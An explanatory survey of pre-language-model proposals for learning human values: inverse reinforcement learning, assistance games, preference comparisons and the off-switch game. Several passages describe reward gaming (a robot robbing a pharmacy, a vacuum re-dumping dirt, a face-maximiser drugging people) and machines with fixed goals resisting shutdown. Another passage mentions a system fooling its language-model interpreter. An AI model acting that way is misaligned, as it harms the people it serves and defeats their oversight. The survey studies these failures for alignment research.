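# What happened to pre-language-model proposals for learning human values

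## The problem of learning values and the proposals of the 2010s

Value learning is the study of how a machine could work out what people want, or what they think is right, from evidence about people instead of from a list written by a programmer. It is one approach to the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. Researchers made most of the early proposals between about 2015 and 2018. In these proposals, a machine might learn values by watching what people do, working alongside someone who knows the goal, reading stories, picking up social rules from demonstrations, or asking people which of two outcomes is better. The companies that later built large language models trained them by a different route, but parts of the older proposals are still used in methods with other names.

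### Agents, rewards and policies

Nearly all of the proposals use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. An agent is a program that observes its situation at each step and picks an action, which changes the situation, sometimes partly at random. A reward function assigns a number, called a reward, to each situation or action, positive for what the designer wants and negative for what the designer wants to prevent. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts many thousands of times, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to the largest total reward. Most versions give later rewards less weight, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

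Daniel Kasenberg, a computer scientist who worked on machine ethics at Tufts University, explained the idea by comparing it to training a golden retriever puppy. The trainers have to be consistent and need some skill in choosing exactly which part of the good behaviour to reward. In *AI Ethics*, Kasenberg (2017) wrote that the programmer likewise has to write a reward function that covers the right and wrong things to do in every possible situation, because nothing outside that function affects which policy is selected.

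### The trouble with writing values down

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, two computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, illustrated the problem in 2016 with the example of a robot sent to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. The robot can wait in line and pay, or it can rob the pharmacy. According to Georgia Tech's news release about the work, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a robot without further guidance would learn that robbery is the fastest and cheapest way to do the job. In an interview for Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, Riedl said that such a machine does harm without malice, because it does not understand what harm is.

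Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, described a simulated version of the errand, Pharmacy World, and explained that the robot steals because stealing takes the fewest actions. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the robot earns 100 points for bringing the medicine home and loses 1 point for every action on the way. The honest errand, which includes a doctor's office, a bank and a queue, takes 40 actions and scores 60. Going straight to the pharmacy and stealing the medicine takes 15 actions and scores 85, so reinforcement learning will tend to produce a robot that steals. The designer can deduct 50 points for stealing medicine, which lowers the theft's score to 35. But the robot can also steal money from the bank. If that takes 3 fewer actions than dealing with the teller, the highest-scoring policy is to rob the bank and then buy the medicine, for a score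 of 63.

The robbery was a thought experiment. Harrison and Riedl reasoned that an agent with the simple reward would steal, but the agent they reported training had a better reward. Engineers already had real cases of the same kind, however. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one from 2002. Two researchers used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by keeping the best scorers, to develop an oscillating circuit. On real hardware, the algorithm produced a design that nobody had thought to rule out. It passed the test by using the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplifying signals from nearby machines.

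The standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gives another example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. It earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) suggests rewarding a clean floor instead of collected dirt, and explains that no proof could have caught the mistake. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is a good one, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against.

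Soares argues that trying to find and patch every flaw in a machine's goal is neither feasible nor safe. If the goal leaves out something people care about, a powerful optimiser has no reason to protect it, and the highest score often requires pushing the omitted thing to an extreme value. In 2001, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard suggested that engineers train a simple system to recognise happy faces and voices, then build a machine that brings about as many of them as possible. The easiest way to do that is to manufacture huge numbers of small animatronic dolls. If the designer insists on real humans, the machine can drug them. If the designer forbids drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Each patch rules out one method without changing what the machine is trying to maximise. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Soares had superintelligent machines in mind, and his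 argument is weaker for less powerful optimisers. A few patches may well be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner.

Even for modest machines, the list would be very long. Russell and colleagues ask the reader to imagine writing a numerical goal that captures an entire body of law. No one was close to being able to do this, and the result would still have been a poor guide, because legislators write for people who apply the law flexibly and already share most of the values behind it. Small tasks can be hard to specify too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The robot's reward has to be computed from its sensor readings, and it is unclear what function of camera pixels and joint angles would measure how well the egg is scrambled.

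Soares suggests an indirect approach, by analogy with computer vision. Writing a formal test by hand for whether a video contains a cat is difficult if not impossible, but engineers can train a machine to recognise cats from examples. Machines might learn values the same way. Riedl and Harrison (2016) reached the same conclusion in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, the paper behind the Georgia Tech release. They argued that machines should learn values because programmers cannot easily list them all.

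The researchers who recommended learning values knew that it had its own problems. One is that a learner can draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Soares retells an old parable about a program trained to distinguish photographs of woods hiding a tank from photographs of empty woods. It did very well until someone tried it on new pictures. The photographer had taken the two sets on different days, one sunny and one cloudy, and the program had learned to detect brightness. People are also imperfect models. Russell, in an essay for Edge that proposed learning values from behaviour, called humans "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed" and added that their values vary by region. This variation raises the question of whose values to learn. Riedl told Vice that anyone who curated the stories a machine reads would in effect be claiming to know better than all of society what is right, so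 he preferred to include everything a culture has. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist whom Vice also interviewed, thought some filtering was unavoidable and called the choice of stories a political question.

Soares also pointed out that a machine clever enough to work out what its makers intended does not automatically have a reason to act on it. Humans know that natural selection shaped sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Value learning therefore requires both getting knowledge of human values into the machine and making that knowledge govern what the machine does. The difference between these two tasks matters a great deal for what came later.

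### What machines could do at the time

The most impressive AI systems of the mid-2010s played games. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and related methods had reached roughly human scores on many Atari video games. Christiano and colleagues observed in 2017 that reinforcement learning had scaled up in the domains where the reward was well specified. In Go the reward was based on winning or losing, and in Atari games it was based on the score. AlphaGo had trained partly on records of human games, so it had learned something about how people play Go, but neither it nor the Atari programs had learned anything about what people value.

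Programs that handled language were much weaker. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, noted that computers could not reliably tell new stories or understand the ones people told them. Neural networks trained on collections of human writing to generate stories had "not fared well to date", which Riedl attributed to the complexity of the stories and the need for very large training sets. He also pointed out that a news story about a bank robbery reports what made that robbery unusual and leaves out what every reader knows about banks, so a program that learns from the news might never encounter the ordinary facts. The National Academies also recorded Riedl's assessment that systems aware of social and cultural conventions did not yet exist.

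The proposals were generally designed for a machine that began with little or no knowledge of human values. It would have to learn nearly everything about them from the evidence it was given, such as a set of recorded actions or a few hundred comparisons.

### Five proposals

The oldest of the five is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and named two uses for it, teaching skills to a machine apprentice and finding out what goal a natural system pursues. The idea became an alignment proposal about fifteen years later. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that IRL "may offer a viable approach" to building machines that acquire values. A draft of their article had served as the basis for an open letter with more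 than 8,000 signatures. In August 2017, Kasenberg reported that people were touting IRL as a key to AI ethics.

Many later proposals began as criticisms of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Harrison and Riedl did not want an agent to reproduce every example it sees, so they used stories to define a range of acceptable behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) objected that IRL assumes the person acts as if unobserved, when a person who wants a robot to learn would do better to teach it. They proposed an assistance game in which the human and robot share a reward function that only the human knows. Christiano and colleagues noted that people cannot demonstrate some tasks, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, so they asked people to compare short clips of the agent's behaviour.

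The last complaint concerned norms, the shared expectations about what people should or shouldn't do in a situation. A reward function is a mass of numbers that a person can hardly read or correct. It also usually depends only on the present moment, while some norms depend on history. For example, whether a tenant owes rent depends on whether they have already paid this month. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore tried to infer explicit rules from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of someone doing a task. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, then compared their approach directly with IRL.

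| Date | Proposal | Evidence about values | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000; for alignment, mid-2010s | Inverse reinforcement learning | What people do | A machine can infer the goal behind behaviour |
| February 2016 | Learning from stories | The stories a culture tells | Stories carry a culture's unspoken values, and a machine can learn them |
| June 2016 | Assistance games | What a person does while working with the machine | If only the person knows the shared goal, the person has reason to teach and the machine to learn |
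| June 2017 | Preference comparisons | People's choices between pairs of short clips | People can teach goals that they recognise but cannot demonstrate or write down |
| October 2017 to 2018 | Norm inference | Demonstrations by agents that follow norms | A machine can infer rules that people can read and check |

The categories in the rows can overlap. Christiano and colleagues, for example, remark that one could see their method as an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences.

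### The language-model route

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast body of mostly human writing. The resulting model can continue a recipe or a legal brief, but it is an unreliable assistant because a likely continuation of a question is sometimes another question. In the next stage, people write good answers to sample requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them. The last stage of the basic process is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would judge better. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In the older vocabulary,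 the language model is the policy, the conversation so far is the situation, and each new piece of text is an action.

The shift to this route took a little under four years. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject but had not been trained as an assistant. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had been through all three stages, to the general public.

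The new route reversed the order of work. A pretrained model has processed countless descriptions of pharmacies, queues and thefts before anyone gives it a reward. Russell had partly anticipated this on Edge, where one of his reasons for optimism was that people have left an enormous record, in writing and on film, of their actions and their attitudes to those actions. But he imagined a cautious machine that starts out unsure what humans value and studies the record, in long conversation with people, to find out. Pretraining instead trains the model to predict text accurately, whether the text is cruel or kind. It therefore bears on the first of Soares's two jobs, the knowledge, but leaves most of the second to the later stages.

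### Absorbed, abandoned, vindicated

This report uses three terms for what happened to the older ideas. An idea is *absorbed* if developers use it today as part of another method, often under another name. It is *abandoned* if few researchers pursue it and no major system uses it. A claim is *vindicated* if later evidence has borne it out. The first two terms describe use and the third describes truth, so an idea can be both abandoned and vindicated. Researchers may drop a method because it costs too much to run or because a cruder one works well enough, and neither reason counts against what its inventors believed.

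For the same reason, a single verdict seldom fits a whole proposal. Each of the five contains a method, some assumptions, and usually a warning about what goes wrong without the method. In the case of stories, the method is a procedure for turning plots into rewards, the assumption is that a culture's writing carries its unspoken values, and the warning is the robot that robs the pharmacy. Someone could discard the procedure and keep the assumption, and the warning could hold for machines that have never read a story. Different methods can also share an assumption. Several versions of IRL from 2007 and 2008 assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value. Christiano and colleagues made the same assumption about comparisons of video clips in 2017, and added a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random.

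## Mathematical results on inferring goals from behaviour

The question behind inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) predates the term. According to lecture notes from McGill University (2024), the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which objective a given control system would be optimal for, and found the answer for systems with a single input. In 2000, Ng and Russell extended the question to agents whose actions have uncertain effects. Researchers have since proved many results about what behaviour can and cannot reveal.

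### From behaviour to a reward function

An IRL algorithm needs a record of behaviour and a model of the world. The record lists the situations a person was in and the action they took in each. The model gives the situations that can arise, the actions open to the person, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. The algorithm uses these to produce a reward function. In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of an expert driver parking a car. The record contains the car's positions and the driver's signals to the steering wheel and brake, and the model of the world is a car simulator.

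The algorithm proposes a reward function, works out how someone pursuing it would behave, compares that with the record, and adjusts the proposal. In the Bayesian version, every candidate R starts with a prior probability P(R), and the record updates it:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Here P(a₁ | s₁, R) is the probability that someone with reward function R would take action a₁ in situation s₁. To calculate it, the algorithm needs a rule that connects what people want with what they do. Researchers have to supply this rule, called a behavioural model, because the record contains only actions.

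The simplest behavioural model assumes that people always act optimally. Under this model, a reward function fits a person's policy if no other policy would earn more reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out the full set of reward functions that fit a given policy. The set always includes the function that gives zero reward to everything, because every policy then earns the same amount. Mario Martin, in a university lecture on the method, calls the problem "ill-posed" for this reason. One fix is to choose the reward function that puts the observed action furthest ahead of the second-best one.

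Real people also take wrong turns, and under the optimality model a single wrong turn can rule out the true reward function. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models drivers' routes from noisy data, so it uses probabilities instead. The method describes each route by a list of features, which might include its length and the number of turns, and gives each feature a weight. A route's score is the weighted sum of its features, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, and its probability is proportional to exp(score), so a route that scores one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm chooses the weights so that the predicted routes have the same average features as the recorded ones. Many probability distributions would match those averages, and this formula gives the one with the most entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as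 the averages allow. Under this model, the zero function predicts that drivers take all routes equally often, so any driver with a regular route is evidence against it.

### Noisily rational choice

The same idea works for single actions. If people are noisily rational, the probability of an action is

P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

where Q(a) is the action's value, counting both its immediate reward and the discounted rewards that can follow. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best.

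Suppose someone values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and has a β of 2. Tea gets a weight of exp(2 × 1) = 7.39 and coffee gets exp(2 × 0) = 1, so the person chooses tea with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. Someone who values tea at 2 and coffee at 0, and has a β of 1, also chooses tea with probability 0.88. This ambiguity is harmless because both people prefer tea and their values differ only in scale.

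Now suppose that someone values tea at −1 and coffee at 0, and has a β of −2. Tea's weight is again exp(−2 × −1) = 7.39, so the probability of choosing tea is still 0.88. This person dislikes tea and usually picks the worse option. We could not distinguish them from the tea lovers by watching them order a million drinks, but a helpful machine should bring them coffee.

Researchers normally rule this case out by requiring β to be positive. Few people would object to that assumption, but it doesn't come from the data. Methods that learn from comparisons need it too. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture slides (Toussaint, 2024), gives the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B as exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)), where R_A and R_B are the total rewards in the two clips. This is the noisily rational formula with two options and β set to 1. Anyone who fits a reward model this way is assuming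 that people tend to choose the clip they think is better.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do when two fit the same data, is not enough to infer an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour. "This person likes tea" sounds simpler than "this person dislikes tea and keeps drinking it by mistake", but simplicity alone cannot establish which is true.

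Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the person's goals into behaviour and includes their biases and mistakes. A machine that observes only the behaviour has to recover both parts. They first prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, which is to choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. More observation would not help, because they assume the machine already has the person's full policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Some older ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning disappear when the machine can observe an optimal agent in enough different environments, but this one does not.

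Some of the pairs that fit are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and behaves as they do out of fixed habit.
- The person never looks beyond the present step and gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they in fact do.
- The person loses a point for doing exactly what they do, and always picks the action that costs them most.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for someone's complete policy is a million bits long. No program for a pair that fits the policy can be much shorter, because adding one brief instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns it into a program for the policy. The programs for the absurd pairs are hardly any longer, because each consists of the policy plus a brief instruction such as "give 1 point for each of these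 actions". The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. Reversing the signs in a sensible pair also takes only a brief instruction, so preferring simpler pairs cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is one character long, so the theorem covers only "reasonable" languages, which can express operations like a change of sign briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible pair has to specify how much of each choice is bias, and people's judgements about that vary between cultures and even within one person from day to day. The argument seems plausible, but the sign reversal does not depend on it.

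A machine that makes no assumptions about the planner cannot rule out a shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Yet people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Requiring β to be positive is a small example.

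### Kasparov and the missing assumptions

Stuart Russell questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, won a game against the computer Deep Blue. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov had been trying to lose and had won by mistake.

Armstrong replied in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, a post online by February 2023. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but had sometimes tried and failed to lose at chess to a young daughter, because she missed the trick available to her. An observer can't tell the two cases apart from the moves alone. The observer also has to know that people care about $700,000 in prize money but not about 700,000 Monopoly dollars, and can't learn this by examining the two kinds of paper.

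Armstrong suggested that language models already contain this knowledge, because human writing is full of normative assumptions. To test this, Armstrong gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a prompt in which Kasparov made a slightly inferior queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3's answer was that he definitely did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to a young daughter whom Kasparov was trying to encourage, the answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

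The reply does not contradict the theorem, which is about behaviour with no added assumptions. It identifies a source for the assumptions that doesn't require writing them all down. But the evidence is thin, because Armstrong reported only a few prompts, and the one about the daughter revealed Kasparov's motive. A commenter who repeated the test got the same results from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, but unhelpful results from the original. So it is unclear how much of the good judgement came from the text and how much from the feedback.

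Writing is also behaviour, so a machine that learns about motives from what people write needs another normative assumption, that their accounts are broadly right. Armstrong cautioned that a system might use the word "flourishing" perfectly in text but connect it to the wrong things in the world, or extend it badly to situations that no one has yet described. One commenter expected neither problem to be a serious hurdle for capable models. Another worried that a separate system, told to pursue a goal stated in words, could learn to fool the language model that interprets those words. Even a perfect account of what Kasparov wants would not accomplish the second of Soares's two tasks, which is to make a machine act on it.

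### People who are biased or mistaken

Earlier researchers had tried to write the assumptions down themselves, by modelling particular human failings. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) modelled false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience. In a simple version, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when day 30 arrives.

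Evans and colleagues tested this in a small simulated town with two doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. One agent heads for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Another has similar tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In one test, an agent bought doughnuts on two trips, then took the longer route on the third and ate at the café. An algorithm that attributes every deviation to random error concludes that the agent prefers doughnuts. The algorithm that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café.

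When Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, 54 per cent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The algorithm and the people roughly agree, but both figures are close to chance. The experiment also measured accuracy against human judgement, and Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority.

Steinhardt and Evans describe what happens when the model leaves something out. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. In another example, Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on the choices of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last possible day. After six days of waiting, the version that allowed only for random error gave a probability close to 1 that the task mattered less to Alice than the effort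 of doing it. In the version that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, this probability never reached certainty.

A model that predicts behaviour more accurately can still be wrong about the person's values. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but a few small errors elsewhere would bring it below 99. An algorithm that selects for accuracy could then choose the model with the wrong values.

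No one has a complete list of human biases to program in. The alternative, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, is to learn the behavioural model from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019. Armstrong and Mindermann, who had seen an early version, called it a promising first try and described a flexible planner that starts out noisily rational, then adapts to fit a systematically irrational agent. Starting with a noisily rational planner is itself a normative assumption, since it presumes that people are roughly rational. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach faced significant practical difficulties.

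*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general assumption, resource rationality, which treats many apparent biases as sensible uses of limited time, memory and attention. A person who acts out of habit, for example, may be saving the time and effort of planning. This assumption would count against planners that are perversely wrong, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas in 2017 but thought them extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that explaining biases as adaptations to an ancestral environment assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals.

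Work on these models continues. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell (2026), study how to infer the preferences of people who are still learning how to get what they want. They model the learner either as someone whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero or as someone who gradually becomes noisily rational. For each case, they prove guarantees for some algorithms or show that guarantees are impossible.

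### How modelling errors spread

Any behavioural model will be wrong in places. This might not matter much if small errors in the model caused only small errors in the reward function. Joar Skalse, who studied the question at Oxford, wrote in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that if small errors in the model could cause large errors in the reward function, "we should probably give up on IRL".

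In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analysed the three behavioural models that most IRL algorithms use: optimal choice, noisily rational choice, and maximum causal entropy, in which people maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied. They mainly tested whether the learned reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

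| Behavioural model | What unlimited data reveals if the model is right | Errors in the model that leave the ranking intact |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | The best policies, but usually not the ranking of the rest | None |
| Noisily rational choice | The full ranking | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | The full ranking | A wrong weight on varied choices |

The noisily rational model does better on an easier test, which requires only that the best policies be identified correctly. The model passes this test for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities.

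The models are far more sensitive to errors in the discount γ and in how the world is assumed to respond to actions. For example, a reward function might include a bonus of 900 points for entering a room that people always pass through in one step, and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. If γ is 0.9, the penalty counts for 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 because it comes one step later, so the two cancel and a person's behaviour can't reveal either of them. But if a machine uses the same reward function with a γ of 0.91, the penalty counts for 910, and the machine will give up almost 10 points to avoid a room that the person doesn't mind. Multiplying the bonus and penalty by a thousand raises this to almost 10,000 points. However close the two values of γ are, the difference will matter if the hidden bonus and penalty are large enough.

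Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank policies the same way and 1 means they differ as much as possible. If a machine learns a reward function with one γ and uses it with another, its distance from the true reward function can be 1. The same is true if the new environment responds to actions even slightly differently. If the machine assumes the wrong γ while learning, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, however small the mistake. This is a problem because programmers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and the evidence for hyperbolic discounting suggests that people don't have a constant γ.

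These are worst-case results, and they don't measure how often a real algorithm would settle on a reward function with a huge hidden bonus. Another theorem shows that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the reward, but it relies on reward functions so close to zero that Skalse and Abate think real people are unlikely to have them. However, Skalse's summary of *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that restricting the possible reward functions, or adding information about the learner's leanings, makes little difference to that paper's results. The experimental evidence is somewhat more encouraging. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, checking what it learns, and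 combining it with other sources of evidence.

### Whether there is a reward function to find

All of this work assumes that a person's values can be written as a reward function, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt. They give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, adding $100 to one option would settle the choice, and it probably wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found real people's preferences to be incomplete in this way.

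They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or helpfulness, often only when they face a choice. A reward function may record the resulting choice but leave out the reasons, which makes it a poor guide to new cases. They suggest that language models could help, because learning to predict text seems to teach the models roughly how people use words like "helpful". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if people form preferences partly through their dealings with an AI system, the system can satisfy those preferences by changing them, and measuring satisfaction alone would not detect this.

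The traditional defence of the reward-function model is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. According to the theorem, anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they were maximising the expected value of some number, even if they have no such number in mind. But one condition is that the person can compare every pair of options, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that people can. Skalse, who defends reward functions, also points out that the theorem does not show that rewards added up step by step can express every reasonable preference.

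The practical defence of reward functions is stronger. They are compact, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a list of comparisons between whole futures would be enormous and of little help with new choices. Skalse adds that imitation keeps a machine close to what people already know how to do. A chess program trained only on human games might slightly surpass the best players by combining their strengths, but it needs something like a reward to maximise if it is to invent new strategies and completely outclass them. This is a good reason to give machines reward functions, but it does not show that people have one for IRL to discover. Whether they do may not matter much for narrow tasks, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, as a driver might accept a few extra minutes for a cheaper route.

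## Mathematical results on assistants that are unsure of the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the assistance game partly because IRL doesn't account for teaching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are and let it try. The researchers also noted that a robot that watches someone in the morning and adopts their reward function as its own will try to get coffee for itself. This problem is easier to fix, by having the robot aim to get the person what they want.

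### The assistance game

The game has two players, a human and a robot. Its formal definition consists of:

- the states that the world can be in
- the actions open to each player
- the probability that a given state and pair of actions leads to each next state
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants
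- the probabilities of the possible starting states and values of θ
- the discount γ

The human knows θ from the start, while the robot knows only how probable each value of θ is. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions and earn the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the most reward on average. The definition doesn't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but they do so when it raises the reward they share.

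### Why it pays to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a human who acts as if alone can do worse than one who teaches a robot. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ, between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, and a human who ignores the robot makes two of them, worth 1.02. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02 points, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A human acting alone would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5.

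Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human steering a robot around a grid before the robot took over from a random position. In one example with two areas of high reward, a human acting alone went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other. A human trying to teach the robot visited both areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and performed better after teaching. Because the humans were simulated, the experiment is evidence about which demonstrations work, but only indirect evidence about what people do.

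*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a limit on what a robot can infer from a person who acts as if alone, even if the person is perfectly rational. It appears when all the best actions for one goal are also among the best actions for another. Suppose a cook is equally likely to want tomato soup or a salad. The soup has to start with tomatoes, and the salad can start equally well with tomatoes or cucumber. If the cook picks up tomatoes, the probability of soup rises only to 1/(1 + ½), or two-thirds. A cook who takes the robot into account can remove the ambiguity by always starting salads with cucumber, so that tomatoes can only mean soup.

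### The off-switch game

The best-known result about assistance games concerns whether a machine would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three choices. It can take an action without asking the human, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

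Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. If the robot waits for a human who judges perfectly, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The extra 2 points come from the human's knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

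Now suppose the human errs with probability e. The robot carries out a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring yields

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 10 = 8 − 10e

Deferring beats acting at once only when e is below 0.2. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, and p is above one half, deferring is better only when e is below 1 − p. In this simple game, the robot should therefore defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

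Their own analysis uses a noisily rational human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² × (sensitivity) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

Sensitivity is the average increase in the probability that the human allows the action when the action's value rises slightly. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. The robot therefore defers only if it is unsure of the action's value and the human's decisions depend on that value.

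Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty gave it more reason to defer but made it less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot simply make the robot as unsure as possible.

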